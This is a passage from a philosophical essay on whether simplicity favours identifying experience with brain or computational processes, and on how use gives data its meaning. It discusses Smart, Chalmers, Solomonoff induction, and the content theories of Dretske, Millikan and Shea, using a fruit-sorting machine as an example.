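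Smart appeals to simplicity only where experiment cannot decide. Whether sensations are processes in the brain or in the heart is a matter for experiment, and has been settled in favor of the brain. But no experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences and experiences cause nothing. Smart compares this dispute to one between geologists and Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that the earth was created about 4000 BC with its fossils and eroded cliffs already in place. Gosse's theory is consistent with every possible observation, but scientists reject it because we would have to accept millions of facts about bones and rocks without explanation. Smart thinks dualism similarly leaves us with many inexplicable laws.

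The comparison is not quite fair to the dualist. Evolution explains the shape of pterodactyl bones, but saying that pain is a certain brain state does not explain why that state hurts and another tickles. An identity theorist may have as many unexplained pairings of brain states with feelings as the dualist.

Smart admits that his remarks about danglers are "largely a confession of faith", and *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* points out that he has little to say in defence of his physicalism. Smart also concludes that simplicity favours the brain-process theory only if no good philosophical argument forces us to accept dualism and the two theories are equally consistent with the facts. This is why he spends most of his paper answering objections.

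### From brain processes to information

Tom Clark's *Function and Phenomenology* (1995) applies the argument to something closer to data. Clark proposes that experiences are identical to processes that represent the world, distinguish between its features and use this information to control behaviour. He calls this the functional identity hypothesis.

Clark was replying to Chalmers, who had asked why experience arises from physical processing. According to Clark, the word "arises" assumes there are two things, and that assumption creates the mystery. He argues that investigators should start from the identity, find out which functions go with experience, and add something to nature only if they have to. Otherwise they would be treating what they are trying to explain as fundamental. He does not think the identity is obvious, and he allows that experience might turn out not to correlate with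 any particular set of functions.

He also argues that the identity explains why colour experience and colour processing have roughly the same structure, whereas a dualist has to posit a law linking the two. If the experience and the processing are the same thing, there is only one structure, described twice. Clark adds that Chalmers only replaces one puzzle with another with his principle that information has both a physical and a phenomenal aspect, because he then has to explain why information should have two aspects.

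Chalmers answers that there is more to an experience of red than structure. Clark has to deny this. He thinks red is only a position among the other colours, and that someone who grew up in a world where everything was red would experience no colour at all. So Clark's theory has fewer ingredients partly because he rejects one that his opponents believe they find in their own experience.

### Counting in bits

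We can make the argument more exact by measuring a hypothesis's simplicity by its description length, the number of binary digits (bits) needed to write it as briefly as possible in some fixed language. We then give a hypothesis of length *L* a prior probability (its probability before we consider the evidence) proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the prior.

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for changing probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

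*posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence given the identity ÷ probability of the evidence given bridge laws)*

Both hypotheses predict the same recordings and reports, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If the bridge laws make the dualist's theory *b* bits longer, the odds in favour of the identity are 2ᵇ to 1. Ten bits give odds of 1,024 to 1, and twenty give more than a million to 1.

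These seemingly overwhelming odds depend on a count that is generous to functionalism. The sentence "experiences are computational states" is short because it does not specify which state each experience is. The dualist's laws do specify which experience goes with which state, so we are comparing an incomplete theory with a complete one.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a simple creature has eight kinds of experience, and that each might go with any of 1,024 computational states. Picking one state from 1,024 takes ten bits, so a list that assigns a state to each experience takes 80. The dualist needs this list, and so does an identity theorist who wants to say as much about the creature. Suppose the dualist also needs five bits to say that the two items on each line are distinct and that one always accompanies the other. The dualist's theory then takes 85 bits and the identity theorist's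 takes 80, so the odds for the identity are 2⁵, or 32, to 1. Counting the list only against the dualist would give odds of 2⁸⁵ to 1, where 2⁸⁵ is about 4 followed by 25 zeros.

Replacing the list with a simple rule, such as one that converts distances between computational states into degrees of similarity between colours, would not change the comparison. The identity theorist and the dualist can both use the rule, so, like the list, it adds the same complexity to both theories.

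Even 32 to 1 is less secure than it looks, because description length depends on the language. In a language with a very short expression for "is accompanied by" and a long one for "is identical to", the five-bit advantage could disappear or shift to dualism. Description lengths in any two languages that can express every computation differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number may be five or more.

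### A dictionary or a set of laws

An identity theorist can reply that the list of experiences and their matching computational states should not count toward a theory's complexity. Someone who has listed all the H2O in a lake does not have to list the water as well, because "water is H2O" connects two vocabularies without adding anything to an inventory of the world. If the list of experiences and computational states is like that, the dualist's theory needs 85 bits of law that the identity theorist's does not.

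In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers argues that someone who understood the word "gene" and knew enough physical facts could work out that DNA does the job of genes. A gene is roughly whatever encodes and passes on inherited characteristics, so geneticists have never needed a separate "Genetic Identity Hypothesis". But nobody could work out from physical facts and the meaning of "experience of red" that a certain process is an experience of red. We would have to accept that identity as a basic fact, without deriving it from anything. Chalmers says that the only other basic links of this kind in nature are fundamental laws, and he accuses identity theorists of using a law "at none of the ontological cost".

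Smart's complaint about strange laws therefore also applies to his own view. If it is odd for a basic law to connect an experience with billions of neurons, it seems just as odd for a basic identity to do so. A dualist might even do better by looking for simple bridge laws about information in general rather than particular arrangements of neurons.

Smart had a possible answer, because he did not treat his identities as basic. He suggested that people who report an orange after-image mean roughly that something is going on that is like what goes on when they really see an orange in good light. This report is "topic-neutral", meaning that it leaves open whether what is going on is physical. If that is all the report means, scientists can discover that what is going on is a brain process, much as they discovered what lightning is. Chalmers agrees that an identity needs this kind of support,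 but thinks the analysis fails because it treats experience as nothing more than whatever plays a certain role. Smart himself was not sure that people can report that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect, as his answer requires.

In the illustration, the odds for the identity are about 4 × 10²⁵ to 1 if the list is a dictionary. If the list states basic facts about the world, the odds are at most 32 to 1, and they fall to 1 to 1 if a basic identity is no different from a bridge law. We cannot use simplicity to decide which of these is right, because we have to know what the list is before we can count its bits.

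### Whether an identity explains anything

Defenders of the identity often say that it explains more as well as positing less. *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda* (Morris, 2011) quotes a 1966 passage in which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim set out this reasoning. On this reasoning, a correlation between pain and a brain state "cries out for an explanation", and the identity provides one, which is that the two always occur together because pain *is* that brain state. The identity itself needs no explanation, just as we don't need to explain why Cicero is Tully, since both names refer to the same man.

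Kim later rejected the claim that identities explain correlations. He held that identities only let us redescribe facts we already had. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, then "pain occurs whenever C-fibres fire" describes the same fact as "C-fibres fire whenever C-fibres fire", and it is hard to see what the identity has explained.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker disagree. In their example, as Morris presents it, physicists can explain why H2O molecules form a lattice when their average kinetic energy falls. If we add that water is H2O, that temperature is average kinetic energy and that freezing is the formation of a lattice, we can also explain why cooling water makes it freeze. Block accepts that the identities introduce no new fact. But what we explain depends partly on how we describe it. A person can know that a pond froze without knowing that a lattice formed, and can likewise explain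 one without being able to explain the other.

Block and Stalnaker also hold that it makes no sense to ask why an identity is true. For them, someone who asks how C-fibre firing gives rise to pain has assumed that the two are different things. Once we accept that pain is C-fibre firing, there is no correlation left to explain, just as there is none between Bill Sikes and himself.

Morris finds it hard to combine the claim that identities need no explanation with the claim that they help to explain other things. If "pain is C-fibre firing" only means that a certain state is itself, it needs no explanation, but it cannot explain anything either. If it is informative because it connects two ways of representing the state, it can help to explain things, but then other identities can explain it. For example, we can explain why Mark Twain is Sam Clemens by pointing out that both are the same man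 as Samuel Langhorne. This is not a deep explanation, and Morris does not think identity theorists should worry much about having to allow it. A premise can be useful in an explanation even if someone can ask why it is true. But identity theorists can no longer dismiss the question of why a certain process should be an experience of red by calling questions about identities meaningless.

Behind this disagreement is another about what it takes to explain experience in physical terms. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, hold that it requires deriving truths about experience from physical truths by reasoning alone. Block and Stalnaker deny this. They think scientists accept that water is H2O because of how much it helps to explain, not because anyone could deduce it from physics and the meaning of "water". If they are right, the identities in chemistry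 are in the same position as the proposed identities between experiences and computational states, and it would be unfair to count only the latter as extra laws.

### When simplicity counts as evidence

So far I have taken for granted that a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, thinks preferring the simpler hypothesis needs a justification in each case, and he describes two that work in science. In the first, the simpler hypothesis makes the evidence more probable. If two essays contain the same twenty spelling mistakes, copying is a better explanation than two careless writers, because independent writers would be very unlikely to make all the same mistakes. In the second, the simpler hypothesis is likely to predict new observations better, because a hypothesis with many adjustable parts can fit accidents in the old data that will not recur.

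Neither justification seems to help the identity theorist against a dualist who uses the same list, because both theories assign the same probability to each recording and report, and both have the same adjustable pairings.

The identity theorist has a stronger case against dualism in general. If experiences are computational states, experience and computation cannot vary independently. If they are distinct, they might have done so, and two people with identical processing might, for example, have had different experiences. A reliable match would therefore be some evidence for the identity. A dualist can also predict the match by assuming from the start that strict bridge laws hold, but this makes the theory more specific and so lowers its prior probability.

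However, researchers observe a match between brain processes and *reports* of experiences, not the experiences themselves. Brain processes produce the reports, so a dualist would expect the two to match even if the experiences varied wildly from person to person.

Chalmers objects that experience is one of the things we want to explain, not something postulated to explain something else. He was replying to Dennett, who had asked for independent evidence that experience exists. If he is right, we cannot drop experience to make a theory simpler, just as a palaeontologist cannot simplify a theory by denying that fossils exist. On this view, simplicity can only help us choose between theories that already account for experience.

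Identity theorists accept that principle and say they meet it, because they are saying what experience is, not denying that it exists. Chalmers thinks an account of functions leaves experience out. Smart's argument cannot settle this disagreement, because he appeals to simplicity only after assuming that the arguments for dualism have failed.

### Which identity is simplest?

Smart used the argument to identify sensations with brain processes, and Clark used it to identify experience with functions that carry information. Nothing in the five steps favours one conclusion over the other. Clark more or less concedes this. He suspects that experience will turn out to be informational, but says that if it depended on a physical process instead, such as neurons firing in step forty times a second, that would not add anything radically new to nature either.

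Some people who identify experience with a physical phenomenon, such as a pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field, have argued in recent online discussions that simplicity counts against computational functionalism. Their argument relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s.

The method treats everything an observer has seen so far as a string of 0s and 1s. It considers every program that would make a given universal computer print a string beginning that way, and gives a program of length *L* a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. To predict the next digit, it adds up the weights of the programs that print 0 next and, separately, the weights of those that print 1. Short programs have the most influence, since a program ten bits longer than another gets less than a thousandth of the other's weight. No real machine can carry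 out the method in full, because there is no general way to find out which programs will ever print the required string. Its supporters treat it as an ideal that good reasoning should approximate.

Suppose the string records a person's experiences. The argument assumes that a good program for predicting it will have three parts. One part calculates what happens in the physical world. A second, the bridge, translates physical states into experiences. The third locates the observer in that world. Rival theories of consciousness can share the first and third parts, so the theory with the shortest bridge gets the most weight.

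If experience is a pattern in the electromagnetic field, the bridge can derive it directly from the physics. If experience is a computation, the bridge must first identify the computation. For a program running on a digital computer, that means translating fields into voltages, then bits, then numbers in the machine's format, and finally the states of the program. The same bridge also has to work for brains. Each layer of interpretation seems to make the bridge longer, so the field theory appears simpler.

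The relevant measure of simplicity is the length of the rule for getting from a machine's physics to its computational state. For the fruit-sorting machine, that rule has to specify which parts make up the register and which voltages count as 1. One might object that a computational description is much shorter than a physical one, since the register's state takes one bit to write down and a full physical description of the machine would take an enormous number. But this comparison leaves out the length of the rule.

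A better answer is that the bridge may not need separate instructions for each layer. A short general definition of implementation would pick out the computations in any physical system, whether made of neurons, transistors or water pipes. Computationalists have not agreed on such a definition, so for now this is a hope. If no program could apply the correct definition, Solomonoff's method could not use it.

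Field theorists have not written out their bridge either. "Experience is the electromagnetic field" is short, but a toaster also has an electromagnetic field around it. Field theorists must either accept that the toaster has some kind of experience, as some do, or specify which patterns in the field count as experience. Either way, they must still specify which patterns are experiences of red and which are pains. If they identify those by what the patterns do in the brain, they will have to identify functions too. Claims about which bridge is shorter are guesses until someone writes out both.

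### Whether hardware could make a difference we would notice

Another reply to the field theorists concerns what we could know about our hardware. The sorter would work just as well if its register were a small water valve that the gate mechanism could read, because nothing later in the machine depends on whether the register holds water or a voltage.

Suppose surgeons could replace part of someone's brain with a device that performed the same computations but had a very different electromagnetic field. The person would make the same judgements as before and say the same things, including "my experience hasn't changed". If that is right, nothing people think or say about their experiences could be evidence that the field matters. A theory of consciousness that included such details of the hardware would explain no more than one that left them out.

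Field theorists can say that the person's experience has changed and that the person is wrong about it. This is consistent, but if experience could change that much without affecting anyone's judgements about it, it is hard to see why we should trust the judgements that led field theorists to their view. Alternatively, they can say that the brain's field affects how its neurons fire, so the device would not perform the same computations. Neuroscientists could test this claim. But if it is true, a better device could calculate the field's effects and pass them on to the neurons, and the original problem would return.

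Computationalists tend to overlook a limit of this reply. If the person would say the same things whichever theory is true, their words are not evidence for computationalism either. Anyone who accepts Solomonoff's method would then have to compare the lengths of the bridges again. To avoid this, computationalists need a reason other than simplicity to think that the same computation always comes with the same experience, whatever the material.

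### What the argument would establish

If the argument from simplicity works, it justifies inferring an identity from a correlation, but we need experiments and other arguments to determine which correlation to start from. If they show that experience is correlated with data being available throughout a system, we should conclude that experience is the availability of those data. If they show that experience is correlated with neurons firing in synchrony, we should conclude that experience is that synchronous firing.

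How firmly we should hold the conclusion depends on the odds against dualism. At 32 to 1, as in the illustration, an argument for dualism would make it more likely than not if we thought the argument was more than 32 times as likely to look sound in a world where dualism was true as in one where it was false. At 2⁸⁵ to 1, hardly any philosophical argument could do this, because the chance that we had made a mistake in following it would be far too large.

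Identifying experience with data would also not explain what the data mean. Two people could agree that an experience of a ripe tomato is a certain pattern of data in the visual system and still disagree about what makes that pattern represent something red.

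## How use gives data its meaning

The three volts in the fruit-sorting machine's register R could just as well represent green as red. In a lift, the same voltage might represent a closed door.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering makes a similar point about numbers. A circuit receives 0001 and 0001 and puts out 0010. On the usual reading, it has added 1 and 1 to get 2. If someone reads the digits from right to left, it has turned 8 and 8 into 4, and if they swap 0s and 1s, it has turned 14 and 14 into 13. Running more sums would not rule out the last reading. Swapping 0s and 1s turns any four-digit binary number *n* into 15 − *n*, so a circuit that adds on the usual reading always turns inputs *x* and *y* into *x* + *y* − 15 on the swapped reading.

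People usually decide what a machine's data stand for. In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) says that the states of the chess program Deep Junior represent positions on a chessboard because we have interpreted them that way, and that we could have interpreted them quite differently. He adds that this does not show that what the brain represents also depends on an observer.

Some data must represent things without anyone interpreting it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, suggests that the word "cat" is about cats because it makes people think of cats. If those thoughts also needed an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need another, and so on without end. A theory of content has to explain how data can represent things without an interpreter. It also has to allow for error, since data that could not be wrong about anything would not represent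 anything. Finally, it has to give reasonably definite contents, because a theory on which a piece of data represented everything that ever affected it would be useless.

### What the data carry information about

One obvious place to look is the connection between data and whatever produces them. Suppose that half the fruit is red and the sensor is right 90% of the time, whatever the colour. Before anyone reads R, there is one bit of uncertainty about a fruit's colour, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. If *p* is the chance that R is wrong, the uncertainty left after reading it is:

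*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

With *p* = 0.1 this comes to 0.47, so R carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about redness.

R also carries information about ripeness. Suppose half the fruit is ripe, colour matches ripeness 95% of the time, and the errors are symmetric and independent. R then matches ripeness when the colour and the sensor are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. With *p* = 0.14, the remaining uncertainty is 0.58 bits, so R carries 0.42 bits about ripeness. If data represent whatever they carry most information about, R represents redness rather than ripeness.

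But that rule does not single out redness. If the sensor responds perfectly to the light that reaches it and makes mistakes about redness only when the lighting is bad, R carries one full bit about the light. R would then represent the light at the sensor and would never be wrong. Shea notes that brain states, too, usually correlate most strongly with other brain states close to them in the causal chain. Another problem is that "red or ripe" is always at least as probable as "red". When R is 1, the fruit is red 90% of the time and red or ripe 90.5% of the time.

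If a mental state represents whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. On that view, the person's mental state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person has made no mistake.

Fred Dretske argued that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background conditions, the state never occurs without that condition. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels started ringing doorbells too, a ringing doorbell would no longer indicate that a person was there.

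A state acquires the function of indicating something when a process such as learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose an animal has an internal state that occurs when there is a peanut on its right. The animal reaches right, gets the peanut, and becomes more likely to reach right the next time the state occurs. The state now has the function of indicating a peanut on the right. It keeps that function even when it occurs and there is no peanut, so the error is a kind of malfunction, like a heart failing to pump.

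Engineers did the recruiting in the sorter, but Dretske's definition still gives a clear result. Suppose that, with a clean lens and white light, R is 1 only when the fruit is red. But one red fruit in twenty is unripe, so R does not indicate ripeness in Dretske's sense and cannot have been recruited for indicating it. R represents redness, and it is in error when it is 1 for a green apple under a red lamp.

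Dretske saw that appealing to a signal's function might not rule out that it represents a nearer link in the causal chain. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but the magnets have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field.

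He suggested that only creatures that can keep learning new signs of the same thing have definite contents. The signs would then have the distant thing in common, because there is no fixed list of nearby signals. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature's list is eventually complete.

Another solution relies on perceptual constancy. A tomato looks much the same colour in sunlight and lamplight, although the light reaching the eye is different, so the visual state seems to track the tomato's surface rather than the light. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Lance Balthazar credits Peter Schulte with building constancy into a theory of content, but Balthazar's paper raises challenges to such theories based on colour constancy and the chemistry of colour. The sorter has no constancy, since a red lamp is enough to make it sort wrongly.

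### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan starts with the consumer of a representation, meaning whatever reads it and acts on it, rather than with the representation's cause. She asks what has to be true for the consumer to do its job.

Her best-known example is the dance a honeybee performs at the hive after finding nectar. Two seconds of waggling straight up might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. The bees that watch the dance are its consumers, and they fly off accordingly. The content of the dance is whatever explains why this response helped earlier colonies survive and reproduce. It helped because there was nectar at that place, so the dance represents nectar there. If a bee performs the dance when there is no nectar there, the dance is wrong.

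On this theory, data can represent something they correlate with only weakly. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. The slap represents danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger.

In the sorter, the consumer is the gate mechanism. If growers installed the machine to send ripe fruit to market, opening the left gate serves its purpose only when the fruit is ripe. So R represents ripeness, even though it carries more information about redness. For a thousand fruits, the two theories give these verdicts:

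| Fruit and sensor | Number of fruits | If R represents colour | If R represents ripeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches ripeness; sensor right | 855 | Correct | Correct |
| Colour matches ripeness; sensor wrong | 95 | Error | Error |
| Colour does not match ripeness; sensor right | 45 | Correct | Error |
| Colour does not match ripeness; sensor wrong | 5 | Error | Correct |

R makes 100 errors if it represents colour and 140 if it represents ripeness. The theories differ on whether R is wrong about 50 of the fruits, although they agree on everything that happens inside the machine.

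Suppose a photographer buys an identical sorter to pick out red fruit for a picture. It opens the same gates for the same fruit, but its purpose is to find red fruit, so its R represents redness. If "use" means only what a machine currently does with its data, the two sorters use their data in the same way, but the data stand for different things. Someone who accepts Millikan's theory therefore has to count the purpose of a process as part of the use. In living things, that purpose comes from natural selection or learning, so content depends partly on the past.

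The theory also needs a consumer separate from the representation, which is easy to find in a beehive. But in the brain, as Shea points out, signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between areas, and many representations jointly produce a single movement. There may be no part whose job is to read them all and act.

### Role in reasoning and action

Ned Block and Gilbert Harman take a broader view of use, in which what a state means depends on its whole role in a person's thinking. A person's concept of a dog gets its content partly from what leads them to apply it, such as seeing something furry that barks, and partly from what they then infer, such as that the thing might bite. Harman includes perception and action in this role, as well as inference.

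The approach works best for logical words. Suppose a system has a symbol, ∗. Whenever it accepts two sentences, it is ready to accept them joined by ∗, and whenever it accepts two sentences joined by ∗, it is ready to accept each of them separately. We have mentioned nothing outside the system, yet it is hard to see what ∗ could mean except "and".

The meaning of words for things in the world is harder to explain by their use. The adding circuit's internal operations fit *x* + *y* and *x* + *y* − 15 equally well, and they would be the same whether the numbers counted apples or tanks. If the circuit received 0001 whenever one apple went past, we would have a reason to prefer *x* + *y*. But then the meaning of its data would depend partly on a connection with apples.

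It is also hard to say what counts as an error. When light from a red lamp causes the sorter's sensor to write a 1 to R, the gate mechanism still reads it, and R plays its usual role. To call this an error, we have to specify which causes of a 1 are proper, and R's role doesn't determine that. Block's own two-part theory uses internal role to explain one side of meaning and relations to the world to explain what makes a thought true.

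The best-known objection to functional-role theories is that they lead to holism. If every use of a state helps determine its content, then any change in a system changes the content of its states. Suppose the growers connect a counter to R to keep a tally for their accounts. This new use would give R a new content, even though the gates work as before. Similarly, a person who learned that tomatoes are related to potatoes would have a new concept of a tomato, and since no two people believe exactly the same things, no two people would share any concept. Shea cites Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore for this objection.

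Holism, the view that content depends on every use, would be a bigger problem for a theory of experience than for a theory of concepts. We can perhaps accept that a botanist and a cook mean slightly different things by "tomato". But if experience depends on content, we should also expect a tomato to look different to someone who has just learned a fact about potatoes, which is much harder to believe.

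Functional-role theorists can say that only some uses count toward meaning. Christopher Peacocke has tried to identify, for particular concepts, the inferences that a person must be ready to make to have the concept. Shea thinks such lists have been hard to find. A good list would have to include only inferences that nearly everyone with the concept makes, but enough of them to distinguish the concept from others. Alternatively, functional-role theorists can accept that contents are never quite the same and say that similarity is enough. They then need a way to measure similarity between roles, and if the roles have no element in common, it is not clear what they would compare.

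The counter is less of a problem for a theory that bases meaning on a relation to the world, because connecting the counter does not change how often R matches ripeness or why opening the left gate is useful when the fruit is ripe.

### Relations that explain success

On Shea's account, the meaning of data depends on both their relation to the world and their role in performing a task. He defines a task as an outcome that the system reaches robustly, from a range of starting points and in varying circumstances. Having reached the outcome in the past must also help explain why the system still behaves this way, through natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the system's own survival. Shea allows that deliberate design can also give a system a task.

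The relation is often a correlation. When R is 1, the probability that the fruit is ripe rises from 0.5 to 0.86. Shea requires that the correlation hold for a single reason in all the cases where the system relies on it. Suppose a certain shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria in meat and of a plant toxin in leaves. Someone who fell ill after eating green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by luck, because the color is a sign of danger for a different reason in each case.

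Data correlate with many things, so Shea asks which correlation *directly* explains how the system performs its task. He illustrates this with a robot that moves along a line to a charging point. One component, *r*, varies with the robot's position, and another, *t*, with the position of the charging point. A third computes the difference, δ = *t* − *r*, and a fourth uses δ to set the speed. If the robot is at 3 and the charging point is at 10, δ is 7 and the robot moves towards the charging point until δ reaches zero.

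If a lamp at one end lights the line, *r* also varies with brightness. But that correlation explains the robot's arrival only if we add that brightness varies with position. The correlation between *r* and position explains the arrival without that added fact, so *r* represents position. Each component gets its own content because each plays a different part in the explanation, and we don't need to identify a separate consumer.

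The same account explains error. If *r* always reads two units too high, the robot stops at 8 instead of 10 because it has misrepresented where it is. Whether a system's representations are correct explains whether it succeeds at its task.

For the growers' sorter, Shea's account agrees with Millikan's theory that R represents ripeness. R's correlation with ripeness directly explains how ripe fruit reaches the market. Its correlation with redness explains this only if we add that red fruit is usually ripe.

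It is doubtful, though, that a machine this simple represents anything on Shea's account. He discusses the firing pin of a rifle, an example from William Ramsey. Pressing the trigger moves the pin, which fires the bullet. Saying that the pin's movement represents that someone has pressed the trigger would add nothing to a description of how one part pushes the next. The sorter is much the same, since red light puts a 1 in R and the 1 opens a gate. In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi (2018) describes Ramsey's wider worry that scientists too readily treat any reliable detector as a representation, even a Venus flytrap's mechanism for detecting prey.

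A better sorter would also test the fruit's firmness and correct for the colour of the lamp. Several different physical processes in the machine could then send ripe fruit to market, and "the gate opened because the machine represented the fruit as ripe" would describe something those processes have in common. Shea thinks content helps to explain behaviour when there are patterns like this.

In a reply to critics, Shea responds to Frances Egan's objections that his account contains an unacknowledged pragmatic element and leaves contents with no explanatory role. A pragmatic element would be a serious problem for the strong thesis, because if what data represent depended partly on what an investigator wanted to explain, then what an experience is of would too. In his book, Shea denies that his account depends on anyone's interests. He bases content on which correlations causally explain a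 system's success, and he takes causal explanation to be as objective here as in any other science.

### The frog and the speck

Philosophers have tested these theories most often on the frog. When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, certain cells in the frog's retina fire and it shoots out its tongue. Usually it catches a fly. The firing might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet that someone throws, it has made a mistake if the firing represents a fly or food, but not if it represents a small dark moving thing.

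Fodor argued that evolution could not determine which of these readings is correct. If all the small dark moving things in a pond are flies, then snapping at small dark moving things helps a frog just as much as snapping at flies.

Defenders of function replied that natural selection can favour a trait for one property and not for another that always accompanies it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but evolution favoured them because they pump blood. The same reasoning rules out "fly" as the meaning of the frog's signal. An edible beetle would feed the frog just as well, so what mattered was that the prey was food.

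But this test does not choose between "food" and "small dark moving thing", because frogs got food by detecting small dark moving things, so both properties helped them survive. Millikan chooses food, since the system that catches prey does its job only when the tongue brings back food. Karen Neander looks instead at the visual system and what its function is to respond to. A frog's eye cannot detect whether something is nutritious, so evolution cannot have favoured frogs for having eyes that could. On her view the firing represents something small, dark and moving. The firing can still be in error, as when a frog with damage to part of its brain snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Nicholas Agar combines the two views and proposes "small, dark, moving food".

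Shea's account supports reading the frog's signal as "nutritious flying object". The signal's correlation with nutritious flying objects directly explains how frogs survived, whereas its correlation with small dark things explains this only if we add that those things were usually nutritious.

Millikan's answer may also make the content too specific. A fly that carries a disease does not help the frog, nor does a healthy fly if a crow is nearby. The content might therefore have to be something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan can exclude conditions that are always present, such as gravity, because her theory includes in the content only conditions that are supposed to vary with the data. Crows and diseases are not always present, so it is less clear that she can exclude them.

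According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett and David Papineau do not think there has to be a single right answer about what a frog represents. Shea also accepts some indeterminacy. Nothing determines whether *t* in his robot represents the location of a charging point or of a place worth reaching, because the robot does nothing that depends on the difference.

For people, use can narrow the content of data further. Someone who sees a black speck can swat it, draw it, decide that it is only dust, or wonder whether it is a fly. Data about the speck's shape affect what the person does differently from data about what kind of thing it is, whereas the frog has one response for both. We also use colour data to pick tomatoes, match socks and obey traffic lights. Ripeness explains why those data help with tomatoes, but only colour explains why they help with all three.

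### The Chinese Room and the robot

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) challenges the idea that use can give symbols meaning. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He finds the matching shapes in the book, copies out the shapes listed as the reply, and passes them back. The book is so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he does not understand any of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same program would do no more than the man does, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

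The Chinese characters in the room have a use, but only in relation to other characters. According to the robot reply, this is the problem with the room. If engineers put the program into a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would be causally connected to the things they are about.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle's response to the robot reply. Searle imagined putting the man inside the robot, where the camera sends him more symbols and the symbols he sends out move the robot's limbs. The man still only follows rules for manipulating shapes. Searle also said that the robot reply concedes that thinking is "not solely a matter of formal symbol manipulation".

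Bishop and Nasuto add an argument from Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn light or pressure into voltages, and a converter calibrated by someone outside the robot turns the voltages into digits. The program transforms the digits, and motors turn the results into movement. Since the program handles only digits, Lerchner thinks it is as cut off from the world as the man in the room.

A defender of the robot reply can answer that the man is only one part of the robot. According to Dretske, Millikan and Shea, whether R represents fruit depends on how R is related to fruit and to the machine's job, not on whether the sorter's gate mechanism understands fruit. If they are right, the symbols in the robot can represent hamburgers even though the man inside has no idea that they do. Searle answered a similar objection to the original room by having the man memorise the rule book, so that the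 whole system would be inside him. He would still not understand Chinese. This is a strong argument that representing something is not enough for understanding it, but it does not show that the robot's symbols represent nothing.

Lerchner's argument also seems to apply to brains. The eye turns light into nerve impulses, and the visual cortex receives only impulses. If conversion at the senses cuts off everything behind it from the world, it cuts off the brain too. Searle thought brains understand because of their particular causal powers, and Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on metabolism. On these views, the material or the living body makes the difference, not the conversion.

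Searle's point about what the reply concedes is a bigger problem for the strong thesis. If content depends on connections with the world, a program does not fix what its data represent. If what an experience is like also depends on content, the same program could come with one experience in a robot and another, or none, in a sealed computer. Someone who thinks that running the right program is enough for an experience of red therefore cannot accept both that content depends on connections with the world and that what an experience is like depends on content.

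### Error that matters to the system

Mark Bickhard, who developed a theory of representation called interactivism, objects that on theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, a scientist who knows a frog's evolutionary history can tell that its visual state is wrong about a pellet, but the frog cannot. He thinks a system really represents something only if it can, at least sometimes, detect its own errors, because otherwise it could not correct its behaviour or learn from its mistakes. On his view, representation begins with anticipation. A frog that flicks out its tongue is set up for a certain result, and something in the frog can register the failure if that result does not follow.

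The growers could give the sorter something like this by having it raise its threshold for red each time the market returned unripe fruit. Its errors would then affect what it did later. But the machine would detect only that a delivery had failed, not whether the sensor had misread the colour or the fruit had been red but unripe.

One reply is that Bickhard confuses having content with being able to check it. People can have false beliefs without ever finding out that they are false. Bickhard can accept this about particular beliefs, since he requires only that the system be able to detect some of its errors. The reply is stronger for simple animals. A bee's dance might be wrong about the nectar even if the bee it misled could never detect the error.

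Bishop and Nasuto ask for more than error detection. They think that carrying out a computation does not by itself make a mechanism's states significant to the mechanism, and they look to living bodies for that significance. A frog that catches only pellets will starve, but an apple sorter is unaffected when an unripe apple reaches the market. Shea's account partly meets this demand, because it allows a system to have a task on the grounds that performing it helps the system survive. His robot stops working if it never reaches the charging point. But we need not think that running out of power feels like anything to the robot, so even errors with real consequences for a system may have nothing to do with experience.

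### From what data represent to what having them is like

All of these theories are about what data represent. The strong thesis also concerns what it is like to have the data, and it needs a further premise to get there:

1. Use fixes what the data represent.
2. What the data represent fixes what having them is like.
3. So use fixes what having the data is like.

The second premise is representationalism, the view of Tye and Dretske that an experience's phenomenal character is its content. Someone who rejects it could accept any of the theories above and still believe that two people whose visual data represent the same red surface have different experiences of it. Shea leaves consciousness out of his account. He wants to explain the content of states such as those that adjust a person's steps on a busy street, and many of these states are not conscious.

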